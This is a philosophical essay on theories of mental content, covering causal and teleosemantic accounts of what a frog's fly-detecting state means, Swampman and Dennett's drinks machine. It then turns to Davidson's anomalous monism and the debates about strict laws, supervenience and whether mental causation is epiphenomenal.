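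By the same reasoning, however, Fodor's conditions imply that R is about the frog's own retina. Small dark moving things cause R only by producing a certain pattern on the retina. If they came to produce a different pattern, they would no longer cause R, but the old pattern still would. The difficulty takes another form in people, because a dog can cause the "dog" symbol by its look, its bark or its smell. None of these routes depends on the others, so there may be no basic law for the rest to depend on, in which case Fodor's conditions imply that the symbol means nothing.

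Substances that nobody can tell apart are also a problem. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, people called both "jade". If either had stopped causing the symbol, the other would have stopped too, so the dependence is mutual rather than one-way. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa also pointed out that a suitably placed electrode could presumably produce any brain state, including the symbol for dogs, whether or not dogs could cause it.

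A more basic worry is that Fodor's account doesn't explain why the dependences should hold at all. He can't say that foxes cause the "dog" symbol only because dogs do on the grounds that the symbol means "dog" and people sometimes mistake foxes for dogs, because the symbol's meaning is what he was trying to explain. He could reply that the account requires only that the dependence holds, however it comes about. That would avoid the circularity, but we would still need a reason to believe that brains contain such dependences. The frog's brain seems to contain one that assigns the wrong meaning.

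### Biological function

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander returned to functions and tried to define them more exactly. Both hold that a heart is for pumping blood because hearts spread through past populations by pumping blood. A damaged heart still has this function, even if it can no longer perform it. In this sense, something can malfunction even if nobody intended it to work in a particular way.

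Millikan distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer, the system that responds to it. When a beaver sees danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. The slap is about danger because diving in response to it has helped beavers survive only when there was danger. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same idea to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because each response helps the monkey survive when that predator is near.

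In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the machinery that moves the tongue is the consumer. Millikan derives R's content from what this machinery is for, which is getting food. For the machinery to do this successfully in the frog's ancestors, R had to correspond to food, since catching something small and dark was no use if it was not nutritious. So R means that there is frog food at that place and time, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. R can have this content even if it was often wrong, provided it was right often enough for frogs to benefit.

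Millikan's approach also explains why R is not about the frog's retina, since retinal patterns do not nourish frogs. Its difficulty is that success depends on many conditions. A frog does not benefit from eating an infected fly, or from eating a healthy one while a crow stands behind it. Neander objected that R should then mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing states with such specific content only if it were sensitive to signs of infection and crows, which it is not. This restriction seems reasonable, but it gives the producer a larger role in fixing content, and by the same reasoning we might ask whether the frog is sensitive to food.

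Paul Pietroski illustrates this worry with invented animals called the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy being in this state, and climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, could not recognise one, and would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She thinks a state need not represent what causes it, because a tortoise can recognise something as food although nutritional value does not affect its eyes.

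Neander takes the opposite view about perception. On her theory, a state R of a sensory system has the content that C is present if

1. natural selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. if selection also favoured it for responding to something nearer in the causal chain, such as light reflected from C, this was because responding to the light was its means of responding to C, and not vice versa.

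The second condition is meant to keep R from being about the frog's retina. Since the frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, R means that something small, dark and moving is there. On the same account, the kimu see red. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore not misperceiving. But frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, and Neander can say that these frogs are misperceiving.

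Others have proposed contents that lie between these two or go beyond them. Nicholas Agar combines the properties that explain selection, and Manolo Martínez appeals to the natural kind that explains why they occur together. The proposals differ over whether R would be correct if each of the following caused it:

| Proposal | What R means | Lead pellet | Small edible beetle | Large pale worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
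| Millikan | frog food | mistake | correct | correct |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | correct | correct | mistake |
| Agar | small, dark, moving frog food | mistake | correct | mistake |
| Martínez | a fly | mistake | mistake | mistake |

Fodor thought that natural selection could not determine which of these contents a frog's state has. If flies and small dark moving things always occur together, a frog that catches one catches the other, and it has the same number of descendants however we describe the catch. *Darwin and Disjunction* replies that only some descriptions show how a state solves a problem that the animal faces. Biologists who study foraging rely on such descriptions, and the paper argues that they could not state their generalisations without them. Millikan and Neander can also each say which properties mattered to selection, but they choose different ones.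 Both choices belong in a full explanation of why frogs have R, because frogs ate well by responding to how flies look.

Neander makes this choice because vision scientists explain how animals detect surface features first and more important properties afterwards. Critics question whether her second condition fits the rest of her theory. Peter Schulte has modified the theory by giving a central place to perceptual constancies, such as our seeing a shirt as the same blue in sunlight and in shade. In a forthcoming paper on distal content, listed on PhilArchive, Lance Balthazar uses colour science to raise problems for Schulte's version.

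Neander meant her theory only for perception. It could not easily cover all beliefs, because some are about the future, and future events cannot cause present thoughts. David Papineau's theory deals with belief more directly, starting from desire. In his theory, a desire is for the effect that led selection or learning to favour it, and a belief is true under whatever conditions guarantee that acting on it will satisfy the desire. If someone wants food and a belief sends her to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

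The umbrella is a harder case for this theory. If the woman wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella, she will stay dry whether or not it rains, so rain is not needed to satisfy that desire. We have to add that she would rather not carry an umbrella for nothing. Papineau agrees that we can find the content of one belief only by comparing the different sets of beliefs people act on. He must also explain desires that no one has had before, such as a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. The likely answer is that people build such desires out of concepts that already have content, but he would need to show how.

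It is not obvious that these accounts help with Quine's rabbits. A fox that eats a rabbit also eats the attached parts of a rabbit, and foxes never encounter one without the other. Biologists would say that foxes hunt rabbits, but Quine could reply that this is a convenient way to describe the facts. Still, the accounts reduce the range of candidates, since none of the function theories implies that R is about the moon, or about nothing at all. Karl Bergman argues that the remaining uncertainty about the frog is more like vagueness than radical indeterminacy, and that there are good reasons to think it does not extend to human beliefs.

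### A man without a history

In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell the difference. Yet Davidson held that Swampman does not recognise his friends, means nothing by his words and has no thoughts.

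Davidson's reason was that Swampman has never learned anything. He did not acquire the word "house" from dealing with houses, so nothing connects the word with them. Davidson thought this would change as Swampman dealt with people and things. Millikan, who had described a similar case in 1984, thinks the lack of an evolutionary history also matters, as she explains in *On Swampkinds*. No part of Swampman exists because earlier things like it did something useful, so thinking is not his brain's function. On her view, he therefore thinks "neither truly nor falsely", because nothing counts as his using his brain correctly or incorrectly.

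Millikan denies that this is only a dispute about the word "thinking". Scientists can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog because frogs copy their genes from each other and live under similar pressures. Swampman resembles Davidson because their molecules have the same arrangement, but he has no such connection with people in general. He therefore does not belong with the rest of us to any kind that a psychologist could study. She argues that belief, like the human species, is a kind held together by history.

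This is a reason to leave Swampman out of human psychology, but less clearly a reason to deny him beliefs. Martians who evolved separately would not belong to our species either, and their states would share no history with ours, but most people would still expect that they could have beliefs. Millikan could say that a separate history of selection can produce states of the same kind, but then a common history no longer unites the kind.

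*Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who rejected theories like Millikan's, in which Swampman was the most important reason. Defenders reply that intuitions about such a case are poor evidence, since water that was not H₂O would have seemed possible in 1700 but was not. Papineau answers instead that his theory describes what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objects that a theory does not explain what belief is if there could be beliefs it does not cover. Fodor avoids the problem because his conditions mention only which laws hold at present, and Swampman could meet them from his first moment. Bence Nanay avoids it by defining a trait's function by what would help the organism, not by what helped its ancestors.

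Swampman behaves exactly like Davidson, and this is the more troubling fact for the dispute about elimination. If Swampman has no beliefs, then his behaviour has a complete explanation without them, and the same physical explanation applies to Davidson. An eliminativist can ask what Davidson's beliefs add. Dretske answered that content explains why a brain is wired as it is, not how the wiring produces a movement. The pigeon pecks now because of its neurons, but its neurons have these connections because one of its states indicated red light. Swampman's wiring has no explanation except coincidence. On Dretske's account, content does explain something, but not quite what folk psychology uses it to explain. When we say that the woman took her umbrella because she thought it would rain, we seem to be explaining what she did this morning, not how she came to be a person who does such things.

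### A machine that goes to Panama

Dennett argued the point about history using a much simpler object, a coin-operated drinks machine. It was built in the United States to accept quarters, and when someone inserts one it goes into a state that Dennett calls Q. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight can also put it into Q, and we then say the machine has made a mistake. Suppose the machine goes to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck from the same stock as American quarters, and such machines can't distinguish the two. If a drinks company in Panama chose the machine because it accepts these coins, Q now signifies a quarter-balboa and an American quarter is a fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine arrived by accident, Q signifies nothing until someone puts the machine to use.

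When Dennett proposed discussing a machine of this kind, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant, because what its states signify depends on the people who use it. Dennett agrees about the machine but thinks people are no different in principle. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to protect her until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, perhaps in ways its designer never foresaw. If its states are about things only because she built it for a purpose, then the same seems true of us, since natural selection built us, in effect, to protect our genes. Dennett concludes that no one has original intentionality, if that means content that does not depend on such a history.

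Millikan accepts this origin for human content and still thinks that the content is fully real. Dennett largely follows her account of function, but he adds that a history of selection leaves many questions about content open, with no deeper facts to settle them. He imagines moving some frogs to a zoo with no flies, where the keepers feed them by launching food pellets past them. At first we might say that the frogs take the pellets for flies. After many generations in which frogs that are good at catching pellets leave more offspring, it seems better to say that they detect pellets. But there is no moment at which one description becomes false and the other true.

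Frogs and machines don't seem to lose much by this, but Fodor and Dretske thought people would. They held that if someone travelled to another planet and saw an animal that looked just like a horse but wasn't one, there must be a fact about whether he believes he is seeing a horse. Dennett doesn't share this conviction, and thinks it is all that separates the case of people from that of frogs and machines. His reasons concern what it is to have a belief, and depend on his view of how we predict behaviour.

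### Denying that there is content to explain

In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), Alex Rosenberg draws the harsher conclusion that one clump of matter cannot be about another. His example is the neurons in your brain that store the information that Paris is the capital of France. If they were about Paris in the way that a stop sign is about stopping, he argues, other neurons would have to interpret them, and those would already have to be about Paris. Adding more interpreters would never explain how the first one came to be about Paris.

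This shows that not all content can come from interpretation, as Chisholm had also argued. It refutes Dretske, Fodor and Millikan only if interpretation is the only way matter can be about anything, and all three try to describe another way. Rosenberg has a better argument about their theories. He thinks that only natural selection could have given brains content, so any content would have to be explained by something like Millikan's approach. But selection never makes content determinate, because it cannot distinguish flies from whatever always accompanies them. Other philosophers treat this as an objection to Millikan's theory, but Rosenberg concludes that brain states lack the precise content that beliefs would need.

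The argument works only if aboutness has to be very precise. If R could mean "fly" or "food" but not "crow", there is some fact about what it is about, even if that fact does not settle every question. People's beliefs often leave questions open too. Someone who believes it will rain may have no view on whether a light drizzle would count. Rosenberg needs to show that selection and learning leave human beliefs at least as undetermined as the frog's state, and the frog example does not show this.

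Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject content for a more limited range of minds. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they present the "hard problem of content". In a scientifically respectable sense, one thing carries information about another if the two reliably vary together. Tree rings vary with a tree's age in this way, but they have no content that could be true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that giving something the function of varying with flies does not give it such content either, since it could perform or fail to perform that function without having any. They accept that selection has made the frog respond to flies, and even that its response is directed at them, but they deny that the frog represents flies as being any particular way.

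Hutto and Myin apply this to what they call basic minds, a category that covers frogs, infants and much of what adults do when they see, reach for things or catch a ball. They are not eliminativists about belief, because they think people acquire content by mastering public practices, above all language, in which others can correct them. Someone who speaks a language can therefore believe, truly or falsely, that it will rain.

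Millikan's defenders can answer that R is correct if there is food in front of the frog, and that having this condition is enough for R to be true or false. If Hutto and Myin reply that selection does not settle whether R presents the food as food or as a fly, they are asking for intensionality. But intensionality is a feature of some reports of Ava's belief about Venus, not of the belief itself, so it is doubtful that every state with content must have it. Hutto and Myin also have to explain how creatures without content started the practices that produce it. Chisholm raised much the same difficulty for Ayer.

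### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan takes a position between these writers and the realists. In a comment on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, she agreed with the critics that no natural relation proposed so far fixes determinate content. Another reader replied that almost all philosophical theories fail, so theories of content are not in especially bad shape. Egan instead asks what scientists use content for. She has defended her answer in papers since the 1990s and in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

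Egan holds that a computational theory of some ability specifies a mathematical function and says that a mechanism in the brain computes it. One of her examples is a theory of how people reach for things. The brain has to find the direction and distance from the hand to the target, and according to the theory it does so by subtracting one vector from another:

d = t − h,

where t is the position of the target and h is the position of the hand. If the hand is at (10, 20) and the target at (25, 30), then d is (15, 10). The mechanism would compute the same function in a different body or environment, even if it no longer helped anyone to reach for anything. So the theory proper does not mention cups or hands. When scientists say that a state represents where the cup is, they are adding what Egan calls a gloss, which shows how computing this function helps people to pick up cups.

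Several glosses can suit the same state, depending on what someone wants to explain. A scientist who studies the frog's eye might say that R represents small dark moving things, while one who studies its diet might say that R represents food. On Egan's view, they don't disagree about the frog, and the long dispute between Millikan and Neander has no answer because it doesn't need one. This diagnosis is attractive, but a brain state that represents a vector still represents something, and nothing in a physical state by itself assigns it a number. Egan says there must be a mapping from the mechanism's states to the numbers, and critics can ask what makes one mapping correct when many are possible.

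Nicholas Shea argues that content does more than this. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he starts from systems that achieve some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also responds to light just qualifies. Next, natural selection, learning or the system's own survival must have stabilised the outcome, so that the system produces it now because of the outcome's past effects. Finally, the system must achieve the outcome through inner states that stand in useful relations to the world. Some of these states carry information about things outside the system. Others form a structure that matches one outside it, as when brain cells that fire when a rat is in neighbouring places have corresponding connections.

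In Shea's view, content explains why such systems succeed and fail. Suppose a rat finds food by a short cut it has never taken before. We could trace every signal from its eyes to its legs without explaining why it so often ends up at the food, from different starting points and along different routes. It does so because its inner map matches the maze. If someone moves a wall overnight, the rat may run into it because the map is now wrong. A theory that mentioned only the mathematical function would leave out these explanations.

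Egan criticised Shea's claims about the usefulness of such explanations in 2020, and Shea has since replied to his critics. Egan can agree that the match between map and maze matters, because her gloss is meant to describe it. They disagree about whether this match gives the rat's states a single content that does not depend on a scientist's interests. The short cut supports Shea to the extent that the match would exist, and the rat would find its food, if no scientist had ever studied it. It does not show that there is only one correct way to say what the map represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Shea may also inherit Millikan's problem with contents that are too specific.

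Shea's account covers states inside the parts of a cognitive system, and he does not offer it as a theory of what people believe and want. If he is right, the eliminativist can no longer say that nothing in a physical world is about anything. She can still say that the states with content are maps, signals and estimates, and that none of them is a belief, such as the belief that it will rain.

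## Davidson's anomalous monism

Churchland thought that the strongest reason to doubt folk psychology was its poor fit with the rest of science. Donald Davidson had argued in 1970 that psychology could never reduce to a physical science, but he used this claim to argue that mental events are physical. He called his view anomalous monism. It is "anomalous" because it says that no exact laws cover mental events when we describe them as mental, and "monism" because it says that they are still physical events.

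### Acting on one reason rather than another

The view grew out of an earlier question about how reasons explain actions. In the early 1960s, many philosophers were convinced that a reason could not be a cause. On their view, "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", an example from *Reasons, actions, and the will*, does not mention a cause of Gilbert's kneeling. One of their arguments was that causal claims depend on laws and induction, whereas we can usually tell why someone acted without relying on either. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) traced this argument to Wittgenstein.

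Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), where he held that someone who acts for a reason has a "primary reason". *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a set of University of Notre Dame course notes, describes this as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that the action in question is of that kind. Davidson called explaining an action by such a reason "rationalization", without implying that the person was making excuses.

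Suppose Jane moves her hand through the air. She wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and greet a friend across the street, and she knows that the movement would do all three. Each reason makes sense of what she did, but she may have acted on only one. Davidson argued that if she moved her hand because she wanted to greet her friend, that desire caused the movement and the others did not. As Steven Yalowitz explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, to explain an action, a reason must both rationalize and cause it.

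Another argument against Davidson's view was that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas a desire to greet someone is described in terms of greeting her. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, while causal connections hold between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but if the cause was a dropped cigarette, the cigarette still started the fire.

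*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* defends the opposing view in a different way. It argues that Davidson also needs the idea that some reasons motivate more strongly than others to explain why Jane acted on one reason rather than another, and that his opponents can use this idea to distinguish her reasons without mentioning causes. But this may not avoid causes. If the stronger reason is the one Jane thinks better, the proposal picks out the wrong reason whenever people act against their own judgment. If it is the one that moves her more, strength seems to be a causal notion.

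A reason can also cause a movement without the person acting on that reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* discusses Davidson's example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be safer and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber had a reason to drop the man, and it caused the fall, but he did not drop him intentionally. So the reason has to cause the action in the right way. In 1963 Davidson hoped for an account of what the right way is, but by 1973 he had concluded that nobody could give one without relying on the notion of intention.

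### The argument that mental events are physical

The 1963 argument does not show that reasons cause anything physical. A dualist could agree that Jane's desire caused her to greet her friend and deny that the greeting was a movement of her body. To deal with dualism, Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), combined three principles:

- **Interaction:** some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes.
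- **Causes and laws:** where one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events.
- **Anomalism:** there are no strict laws by which we could predict or explain mental events, described as mental.

A strict law has no exceptions and needs no "other things being equal" clause. It can be probabilistic, as long as it includes everything that affects the probabilities.

These principles appear to conflict. If Jane's decision to greet her friend made her hand go up, and a strict law covers the two events, then it seems there must be a strict law about decisions. Davidson's way out was that the law may describe the events in other terms. Let m be Jane's decision and p the rising of her hand:

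1. m caused p.
2. So there are descriptions F and G, true of m and p respectively, and a strict law that in certain conditions a G event follows any F event.
3. F is not a mental description, because no strict law contains one.
4. Only physics promises strict laws, so F is a physical description.
5. Any event with a physical description is a physical event, so m is physical.

A similar argument covers physical events that cause mental ones, as when the sight of her friend causes Jane to notice her. We do not need to know what F is, because the argument requires only that some strict law applies. "People who decide to greet a friend raise a hand" is not a strict law, since Jane might have had her arms full of shopping.

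The conclusion is about Jane's particular decision. It does not imply that everyone who makes a similar decision undergoes the same kind of physical event, or even that Jane will do so tomorrow. Philosophers call this token identity. Earlier defenders of the view that mental events are physical had mostly thought that they needed to discover laws connecting the two, as scientists discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge. Davidson separated the question of laws from the question of identity, which gives four possible positions:

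| | Mental events are physical | Mental events are not physical |
|---|---|---|
| **Laws connect the mental and the physical** | nomological monism, such as ordinary materialism | nomological dualism, such as parallelism |
| **No laws connect them** | anomalous monism | anomalous dualism, which Davidson attributed to Descartes |

Davidson counted an event as mental if we can pick it out with a description that uses a verb like "believe" or "notice" in an intensional context. This test is so broad that if two distant stars collide just as Jones notices a pencil rolling across his desk, the collision counts as mental, because we can describe it as the one that happened when Jones noticed the pencil. Davidson accepted this result because he thought that counting too many events as mental could only strengthen the claim that all mental events are physical, and that the test would have a problem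 only if it left out real mental events. A more serious limitation is that he was talking about events, and said that his theory did not cover states if these are different from events. Noticing and deciding are events, but Jane's belief that her friend lives nearby is a state that may have lasted for years. The argument applies more clearly to her coming to believe this than to the belief itself.

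### Doubts about the laws

Davidson thought the strict law must belong to physics because he expected physics to be a closed system, in which physical events have physical explanations, whereas non-mental things constantly affect the mind. Michael Antony pointed out in 2003 that if we assume only physics has strict laws, we don't need anomalism to prove monism. Any event that has causes or effects falls under a strict law, and all strict laws are physical, so the event is physical. The argument for token identity may therefore survive even if Davidson's reasons for anomalism fail.

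Davidson's reasons for thinking that causes require strict laws are weaker. He simply assumed this in 1970, but in 1995 he argued that we need laws to distinguish genuine changes from those that merely reflect odd ways of describing things. Yalowitz replies that laws with exceptions could do this too, and finds the same fault in Davidson's other arguments for the principle.

Elizabeth Anscombe objected that we can know that striking a match lit it, even though we know that struck matches often fail to light. This does not refute Davidson, since he can say that a strict law holds under some other description of the match. But nobody has been able to state such a law for a match, let alone for Jane's hand. Nancy Cartwright argues that even the laws of physics hold only in special conditions. The claim that strict laws lie behind all causes is a large assumption for an argument that was supposed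 to need no empirical evidence, though many philosophers find it intuitive.

Davidson later changed his mind about what the physical description would look like. In 1999 he suggested that a strict law would describe how the distribution of matter and forces across a region at one time leads to another distribution later. The region would be much larger than Jane, because a strict law must include everything that might interfere. He now claimed only that some physical description applies to each mental event. Yalowitz worries that this is too weak to be a form of materialism, since "occurring in the Milky Way" is a physical description of a thought about arithmetic. If the description has to pick out only Jane's decision, a law about the whole region does not seem to provide it.

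### Causation, explanation and description

Davidson reconciles the principles by relying on a difference between causing and explaining. Suppose a bomb destroys a bridge, and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day. It is then true that the most newsworthy event of the day caused the bridge to collapse, but saying so doesn't explain why the bridge collapsed. "Caused" relates two events however we describe them, whereas "because" creates an intensional context, in which one description of an event may explain something and another may not.

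Under the interaction principle, Jane's decision caused her hand to go up, whether we call the event a decision or describe it in the language of physics. Anomalism applies only to mental descriptions, such as "decision". So her decision can fall under a strict law, and even have a strict physical explanation, although there are no strict laws about decisions.

Davidson compared this with a result that the logician Alfred Tarski proved about truth. The result concerns consistent formal languages that can express some arithmetic and describe their own sentences. Each true sentence in such a language is just a string of symbols, and we can identify it by its spelling. But no description of spelling that the language can express applies to all and only its true sentences.

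The comparison shows how everything could be physical without every kind of thing being a physical kind. It does not show that the mind is like this, and Davidson said he had nothing that deserved to be called a proof. He allowed that some very complicated physical description might happen to apply to exactly the people who believe it will rain. But he claimed that this correlation would not be a strict law, and that we would have no reason to believe it more than roughly true.

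### Why there might be no strict laws of thought

No strict law could mention only mental events. However fully we describe what Jane believes and wants, a blow to the head can stop her from drawing the obvious conclusion. A strict law would have to include such interruptions, which are not mental. Davidson still needed to exclude strict laws that mention both mental and physical conditions.

Davidson began with the failure of behaviourist definitions. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when someone asks him. This works only if he understands English and means to answer the question. Each attempt to repair the definition brings in another mental condition, much as Chisholm found when he tried to describe Jones's expecting his aunt. Davidson explained this failure by holism. On this view, a belief leads to behaviour only in combination with other beliefs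 and desires, with no limit on how many may be involved, and it has its content only because of its place among them.

Holism cannot be the whole reason, as he admitted, because physical quantities depend on each other too. He used length as an example. If L(x, y) means that x is longer than y, then

L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z).

Suppose we measure three rods and find that the first is longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. We would suspect the ruler, or wonder whether the rods had changed shape. If we ruled out both, it would no longer be clear what we meant by "longer". The law that "longer than" is transitive is partly constitutive of length, meaning that it helps to fix what length is.

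Davidson thought that rationality plays a similar part in belief. We can see why from radical interpretation, in which an interpreter has to work out both what a speaker means and what he believes, with no prior knowledge of either. If the speaker holds a sentence true whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that it is sunny and he may be wrong every time. The interpreter therefore has to assume that he is mostly right about obvious things. She can then work out what his sentences mean from the circumstances in which he holds them true, and use those meanings to find out what else he believes.

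According to Davidson's principle of charity, we interpret a speaker by trying to find him "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as we ourselves understand these things. Davidson regarded this as a requirement of interpretation, not as generosity. People make mistakes, but if nearly everything a speaker seemed to say about rain were false, we would have no reason to think that he was talking about rain. Similarly, someone can hold two inconsistent beliefs, but if his attitudes made no sense together, we would have no grounds for ascribing any to him.

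The step from charity to anomalism is harder to follow. Davidson says we must always be ready to revise our view of what someone believes as we learn more about her, to make the best overall sense of her. Suppose there were a strict law that anyone in brain state N believes it will rain. Then we would have to ascribe this belief to someone in state N even if she was packing for the beach and laughing at people with umbrellas. Davidson would say that we were then no longer talking about belief. He also mentions the indeterminacy of translation, but says it is not essential to his conclusion.

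One problem is that perhaps nobody in state N would ever behave like that. Physical laws govern the wheels of Chisholm's cash register without regard to arithmetic, yet the register reliably prints the right sums. Another problem is that temperature also has constitutive principles (such as that "warmer than" is transitive), and this did not prevent physicists from connecting the temperature of a gas with the motion of its molecules. So Davidson needs to say what is special about rationality.

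### Kim and McDowell on rationality

In 1985 Jaegwon Kim tried to make the argument precise. Let B be the state of believing that p and that p entails q, and let B* be the state of believing that q. As Yalowitz presents it, Kim's argument is roughly this:

1. Suppose that strict laws connect B with a physical state N, and B* with a physical state N*.
2. Anyone in B should also be in B*, and we would not ascribe B to someone without ascribing B*. If rationality is constitutive of belief, this connection is necessary.
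3. Given the laws in step 1, a physical law leading from N to N* would entail the connection between B and B*, and so explain it.
4. Physical laws could have been different. So the connection between B and B* could have been different too.
5. This contradicts step 2, so there are no such laws.

Yalowitz objects that Kim needs a strict law about belief in step 2, even though Davidson is arguing that there are none. Kim replies that the law is normative (it concerns what people ought to believe) and that anomalism excludes only laws that describe or predict. But his principle also describes which beliefs people have, since we ascribe B only to those who also have B*, so it is the sort of law that anomalism excludes.

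Julie Yoo's handbook entry *Anomalous Monism* presents Kim's argument a little differently. If laws let us infer beliefs from brain states, we would ascribe beliefs without considering whether they make sense together, and could ascribe a set that no rational creature could have. Yoo agrees with critics that no one has shown this to be a real risk, since the laws might always preserve the rational connections. This is the cash register objection again, and I do not see an answer to it in either version of the argument.

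John McDowell appealed to a broader conception of rationality, which includes principles such as believing the hypothesis that all one's evidence supports and acting on all the considerations one has. On his view, rationality is an ideal that we may have misunderstood, so no list of rules could state once and for all what someone ought to think. Yalowitz replies that this goes beyond Davidson, for whom interpreters apply fairly stable standards to changing evidence. More importantly, strict laws would predict what people *will* think, and people do not always think what they ought to. Even if nobody could write down the rules of good chess, a player's next move might still be predictable from the state of her brain.

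William Child adds that the principles we do have leave choices open. If Jane believes that p and that p entails q, and then discovers that q is false, logic alone does not determine which belief she should give up. He also points out that our generalisations about people are rules of thumb, which we have to supplement with endless details about the situation. But a complete account of what it takes for a match to light would be endlessly detailed too. I think anomalism is plausible as a prediction about what scientists will find, but that nobody has yet shown it must be true.

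### Supervenience

Token identity alone leaves largely open how mental properties depend on physical ones. It allows two people to be physically alike in every way while one is planning a holiday and the other is doing sums. Davidson excluded this by adding that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that if two events share all their physical properties, they share all their mental properties. Yoo compares this to a picture made of ink dots, in which the shape cannot change unless the dots do.

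Davidson's Swampman is a physical replica of him that, on his view, has no thoughts. The case is consistent with supervenience only if a person's physical properties include his causal history as well as the present state of his body.

Critics have argued that supervenience implies strict laws connecting the physical with the mental, which anomalism rules out. Suppose Jane decides to greet a friend, and let P be a complete description of her decision's physical properties. If no two events can be alike physically and differ mentally, then any event that fits P is also a decision to greet a friend, which looks like a strict law of this kind. Davidson (1993), in "Thinking Causes", replied that other people's decisions to greet a friend may have different physical properties. That is true, but it seems only to give us more laws, one for each physical way of making the decision.

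Defenders have tried several other replies:

- Child says that P would be so detailed that it would probably never occur again, and so would be useless for prediction. Yoo adds that a law is supposed to be something that we can confirm by its instances, which we could not do here. But any strict law has to mention everything that might interfere, so the same complaint could apply to the laws of physics.
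- Cynthia and Graham Macdonald say that such laws are harmless as long as nobody can state them. This turns anomalism into a claim about how much people know.
- Davidson also suggested that the dependence holds only other things being equal. Yalowitz finds this attractive, but it is unclear whether a dependence with exceptions is strong enough for a materialist.

Davidson accepted only weak supervenience, which compares things within one possible world. It allows that in another world, physically just like ours, Jane might have had different thoughts or none. On strong supervenience, anything physically like Jane in any possible world would think as she does. The weak version fits anomalism better, but it hardly seems to imply that Jane's thoughts depend on her physical nature. The strong version does imply this, but it makes laws linking the mental and the physical much harder to avoid.

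### Whether beliefs do any causal work

The most common objection to anomalous monism is that it makes the mental epiphenomenal, meaning without effects. Davidson can say that Jane's decision caused her hand to go up, because the decision is a physical event. But this leaves open whether the decision had this effect because it was a decision to greet a friend or only because of its physical properties.

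Ted Honderich illustrated the worry in 1982 with green French pears on a grocer's scale. The pears make the scale read one pound, but their colour and origin have no effect on the reading. If all causes depend on strict laws, and strict laws involve only physical properties, then the fact that Jane's decision is a decision to greet a friend seems as irrelevant to her hand's movement as the pears' colour is to the scale's reading.

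Davidson replied that the question is confused. On his view, causation relates two events, and there is no further relation of causing something "as" a decision or "as" a physical event. Someone who asks which properties did the causing is asking for an explanation. He compared causing something "as" a decision with weighing less than something "as belonging to" some sort, which he thought made no sense. Brian McLaughlin answered that a relation can hold between two things because of certain facts about them, even if it doesn't relate those facts. The comparison with weight seems to support McLaughlin. A feather weighs less than a brick whatever we call them, but it does so because of their masses, not their colours.

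Kim put the objection in terms of explanation, so it does not depend on whether properties can be causes:

1. If anomalous monism is true, physics can in principle give a sufficient explanation of why Jane's hand went up.
2. If an event has one sufficient explanation, there is no room for another that is independent of it.
3. According to anomalous monism, mental properties are neither identical with physical properties nor connected to them by strict laws, so an explanation that cites Jane's decision would be independent.
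4. So her having decided to greet her friend does not explain why her hand went up.

This is the exclusion argument. A dualist could reject the first premise and a reductionist the third, but Davidson seems committed to both. That leaves him to reject the premise that one sufficient explanation excludes others.

#### Laws with exceptions

Davidson pointed out that he had denied only *strict* laws about the mind. His view allows laws that hold other things being equal, such as that people who want to greet a friend and think that waving is a way to do it will wave. McLaughlin and Jerry Fodor developed the idea that such laws are enough to make mental properties relevant to what happens. Biology and geology have laws of this sort too, and few people think that being an earthquake is irrelevant to whether buildings fall down. This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks that only strict laws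 can support explanations, but it does not by itself answer Kim, who can ask what the non-strict law adds once we have the strict one.

#### What would have happened otherwise

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer appealed instead to what would have happened if things had been different. If Jane had not wanted to greet her friend, her hand would have stayed down, whereas the scale would still have read one pound if the pears had been red. So the comparison with the pears fails. This test has the weakness we saw in Clouseau's case, because if Jane had also been about to swat the fly, her hand might have gone up anyway.

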